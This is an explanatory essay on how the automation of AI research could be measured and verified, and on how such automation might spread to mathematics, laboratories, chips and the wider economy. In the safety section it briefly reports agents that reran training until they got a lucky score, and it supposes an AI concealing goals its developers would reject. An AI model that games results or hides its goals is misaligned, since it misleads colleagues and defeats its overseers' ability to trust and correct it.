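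The companies have reasons for secrecy. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Anyone worried that AI progress is too fast also has reason to take seriously Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers, because publishing exactly what made its research faster could make everyone's research faster. But these reasons can't justify all the secrecy. The wording of a staff survey, or the weight each kind of task gets in an automation index, would hardly help a competitor train a better model.

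This secrecy also harms the public. CSET's workshop report warned that it may be hard to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. If the best early signs are confidential, a government might not learn that AI research had become largely automated until the resulting models came out.

### What would make the evidence easier to check

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need both independence and expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong.

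Embedded evaluators address a large part of the problem because they can look for evidence that contradicts a company's account instead of relying on what the company chooses to present. METR, for example, could disagree with Anthropic over "less than two" only because it had read the private report. The public still has to trust METR, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from a flattering result. The arrangement is also weaker as long as a company can withdraw access. Several evaluators would help, especially if they reached their conclusions separately.

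Shared metrics would make companies easier to compare. Chan and colleagues consider three of their proposed measures relatively straightforward for companies to track: the number of researchers, the division of compute, and the share of spending that goes to capital. They suggest that outside organizations estimate the first two from public sources and build common tools such as time-tracking software and staff surveys. If OpenAI and Anthropic used the same survey, people could tell whether a difference in reported uplift came from the AI or from different survey questions.

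Even a good metric can change for reasons other than capability. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. The share of work that AI leads could then fall because a company had become more cautious, even though its AI was as capable as before.

Some would rather compel disclosure. OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea, saying Congress should want to see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could obtain evidence that no voluntary arrangement would. But it would target the company that gave evaluators what METR called unprecedented access, and competitors might decide it is safer not to invite evaluators at all. A reporting rule that applied to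 every frontier company would avoid this problem.

Defining success in advance is the easiest remedy, because a company can do it without revealing anything about how it trains its models. For its 2028 target, OpenAI could give an outside evaluator a set of broad research questions now, along with a pass rate and a limit on how often people may intervene. The models must not be able to train on the questions, and the set would need to be large enough that a few lucky results could not decide the outcome.

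A definition written two years ahead may turn out to be bad. Anthropic had a good reason to revise its threshold in July 2026, when it had to decide how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown. A company that revises its threshold could publish the result under both the old and new definitions, so readers could see whether the change affected the verdict.

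## What does a milestone limited to AI research leave out?

A milestone limited to AI research can be easy to judge but a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. In 2026, AI proved major theorems before any company reported fully automated AI research, while medical researchers still had to wait for laboratory tests and clinical trials. An AI that replaced every researcher at an AI company would not by itself build chip factories, reorganize other businesses or make AI safe. Forecasters disagree about how quickly those changes would follow.

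### Landmark theorems came first

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), and whether the quantum version exists had been an open problem for decades.

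A committee of five outside experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody still has to check whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work.

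In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, part of it computer-checked, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square matrices grows with their size. At 9/4, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by about 4.8 (2^2.25), compared with 8 for the method students learn. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the long-standing conjecture was that people could multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries, which would make the factor about 4. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the theorem concerns matrices that grow without limit, so it doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed for training.

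The closest equivalent in AI research would be a new training method as good as the best human ones. When Epoch AI asked AI models for one, the better of the two main models it tested achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Those models were a little older, but the contrast is still large.

None of this means AI has automated mathematics. A landmark theorem is a single success, whereas a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to replace a whole research staff. But anyone mainly interested in discoveries can't assume an SAR has to come first. AI research is easy to automate because its results are easy to check, and results in mathematics are even easier to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics or program search takes almost no resources, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. An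 AI experiment, by contrast, may need days of chip time.

### Laboratories and clinics

曹原 (Cao Yuan), a former Google DeepMind scientist, describes AI research on AI and AI research on nature as the same process applied to different subjects. His example, from an interview reported in 虎嗅网's *AI for Science爆发* (2026), is a model that reads a codebase, proposes a change, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose its next proposal. In chemistry or biology, running the experiment requires physical work, which costs more and takes much longer.

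Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

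Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. That could exaggerate the hours saved, and perhaps the backlog too, since people who generate more hypotheses have more to test.

Medicine has the longest waits. Narayanan (2026) notes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that clinical trials often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes ten, an AI that makes the first stage ten times as fast cuts the total only from 14 years to 10.4. AI could still help by choosing better candidates. If it raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though none would reach patients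 any sooner.

Automated laboratories could shorten the earlier tests. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that most experiments people can automate are still in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. An SAR might write better software for the robots, but somebody would still have to build them, and better software wouldn't make cells grow faster.

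A second difficulty is judging which ideas deserve a test. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist), and AI judges agreed only weakly with the experts about which ideas were good. However, a fairly small model trained on the experts' ratings beat the best general models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. Better training may therefore fix much of the problem with judgment, but it can't replace the experiment, because expert ratings are only opinions about what a test would find.

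曹原 expects AI to need at least another twenty or thirty years to make a Nobel-level discovery on its own. He doubts that it can form a new concept, as people once did with "number" and "force". He said this before OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof, which is a reason to be wary of such long estimates. But that proof concerned a theory people had already formulated, so it isn't direct evidence that AI can form new concepts.

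### Chips, energy and robots

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could find better algorithms within days, but making more chips requires factories, machine tools and electricity. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated hardware research and any unprecedented acceleration in chip production. By itself, this omission makes the project's forecasts too slow, because AI good enough to replace AI researchers would presumably help design chips too.

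In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland manually shortens the model's takeoff to account for automated hardware research, automated hardware production and automation in the wider economy. Halstead thinks that including hardware research would make it quite unlikely for the step from an automated coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to take more than five years. In each simulation, he therefore limits that step to two, five or ten years or leaves it unlimited, choosing among the four options at random with equal probability.

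Halstead also adjusts in the opposite direction. A real research project has more sequential stages than a mathematical model does, and some may cause delays that nobody has thought of. He gives a 25% chance that these delays set a minimum of six months. The precaution is sensible, since the project's own model had until recently left out the time needed to retrain a system with new algorithms. But both adjustments are guesses, so the forecasts provide little evidence about how fast the physical side would move.

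Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that if AI research runs short of compute for experiments, companies would have to use AI throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in the industries that supply it, for AI to speed up the supply of chips. On this view, an AI that works only on algorithms soon reaches a limit, and getting past it takes AI that can do many other jobs.

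Even TED-AI could arrive well before there is enough hardware to use it everywhere. The AI Futures Project's definition only requires it to be able to fill a tenth of American remote jobs at once, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute. Filling all of them at the same efficiency would take five times as much compute as the country has.

### Would safety research keep up?

AI can speed up capabilities research more than it speeds up research on alignment and oversight. Suppose a dangerous capability and the safeguard against it are both two years away. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the capability arrives in six months and the safeguard in a year, leaving six months without protection.

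Safety research may well be automated more slowly than capabilities research because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it is harder to measure. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, agents beat human researchers, but people had first framed the problem so that results could be scored. A company can automate the parts of safety research that have good metrics and still make little progress on detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions.

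Anthropic's July figures are mildly encouraging, because safety research made up 6% of its R&D compute but 12% of its AI-led work. If both figures measure compute, AI led about twice as large a share of safety research as of R&D overall. This suggests that AI is taking on safety work, but it doesn't show whether that work is succeeding, and the figures cover only one week at one company.

Chan and colleagues suggest testing AI separately on safety and capabilities tasks, and surveying staff to compare how much AI helps each kind of team. They consider these the most straightforward ways to track the difference. Randomized trials could also measure it, but would take much more effort. Companies already run tests and surveys, so separating the results by type of research should take little extra work.

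An SAR would need some of the qualities that safety researchers want AI to have. Halstead suggests in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck even for an automated coder. An agent that repeats training runs until it gets a lucky score, as the models did in Epoch AI's test, wastes its company's chips and misleads its colleagues. The company would have to fix this problem before it preferred the agent to its staff.

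But this gives a company a reason to fix only the faults it notices. An AI could do excellent research while concealing goals that its developers would reject, and the company would still prefer it to human researchers. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that companies were not on track to align an SAR. They think using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would be extremely dangerous, so they called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they are right, whether anyone can tell what goals an SAR has matters more than when it arrives.

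### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but will change the economy gradually.

In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan separates four things that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none implies any of the others.

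Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. They took about 40 years to learn that electric power could go wherever a factory needed it, and that they could therefore rearrange the whole building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan expects AI to require a similar reorganization, lasting decades, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering. In his view, no laboratory result can set off the economic change. He thinks much of it would happen even if models stopped improving, as people gradually removed the obstacles to using them.

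One of those obstacles is reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, and then somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

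He also argues that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that AI is not reducing the rest, such as deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If so, even instant coding would make engineers only 1.5 times as productive. But Kwa estimated that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic was about 2.5, and METR's later findings suggest more. Researchers are not ordinary software engineers, and AI is easiest to adopt at an AI company, which builds the tools itself and has few customers or regulators to satisfy in its research. Still, if these estimates are right, at least one kind of workplace has reorganized in a couple of years rather than decades.

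Unlike electricity, AI that could do all white-collar work could help plan its own adoption, and new companies could build their business around it from the start. That would remove some of the delay, but not the parts that come from law, clinical trials or people's reluctance to hand over control. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that they understate how transformative AI could be.

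O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement would probably follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. Narayanan has since left more room for an exception. In July 2026 he said his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still didn't expect it to put people out of work suddenly.

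### Does broad automation come before or after?

The AI Futures Project expects only a short gap between an SAR and TED-AI. For example, the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues would be consistent with a 70% chance of an SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year. With those numbers, TED-AI would also arrive by the end of 2027 in about five of every seven cases in which an SAR arrives that year.

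The forecast relies on skills carrying over from AI research to other fields. Tadepalli objected that those fields may lack the necessary data, and Narayanan similarly mentions the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers. An AI that learns as quickly as a good new employee could learn much of this on the job, but only after being deployed there. The short gap is therefore more plausible for skills that a company can test on its own computers than for those that people learn from patients or clients.

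Erdil and Barnett also expect research automation and broad automation to come close together, but in the opposite order. They think fully automating research takes such a wide range of abilities that AI will take over many ordinary jobs first. They judged that just six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do require only abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

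Medical science is a favorable example for Erdil and Barnett because it involves physical work, such as preparing tissue samples, that AI research does not. The evidence from 2026 also fits their order poorly so far. By August, AI was doing large parts of most of Anthropic's AI research, while Narayanan could still point to stable or growing employment among translators and radiologists, professions that people had expected AI to replace. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about *full* automation, which no company has reported, so they could still be right about the last and hardest part of the work.

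They also argue that research is a smaller source of economic growth than people assume. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to R&D. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job. They accept that using AI only to automate R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think using it for ordinary work would add more.

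That conclusion depends on how many AI workers there are. By Epoch AI's estimates, a 1% increase in all labor raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. But the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor, so a 1% increase in all labor also costs about 20 times as much. A dollar of added labor would therefore be roughly four times as valuable in R&D, at least at first, if those figures can be combined so simply. Ordinary work would become the better use of AI workers once they were plentiful and research had begun to reach diminishing returns. Companies might choose ordinary work sooner, because most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it.

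In the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two authors agreed that AI will eventually match or exceed people at almost everything, but did not think this undermined the argument. Even a superintelligent AI could create more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, people outside AI companies will see AI displace workers on a large scale, and public opinion will change, before any company has an SAR. On the AI Futures Project's view, a company could have an SAR while most workplaces still look much as they do now.
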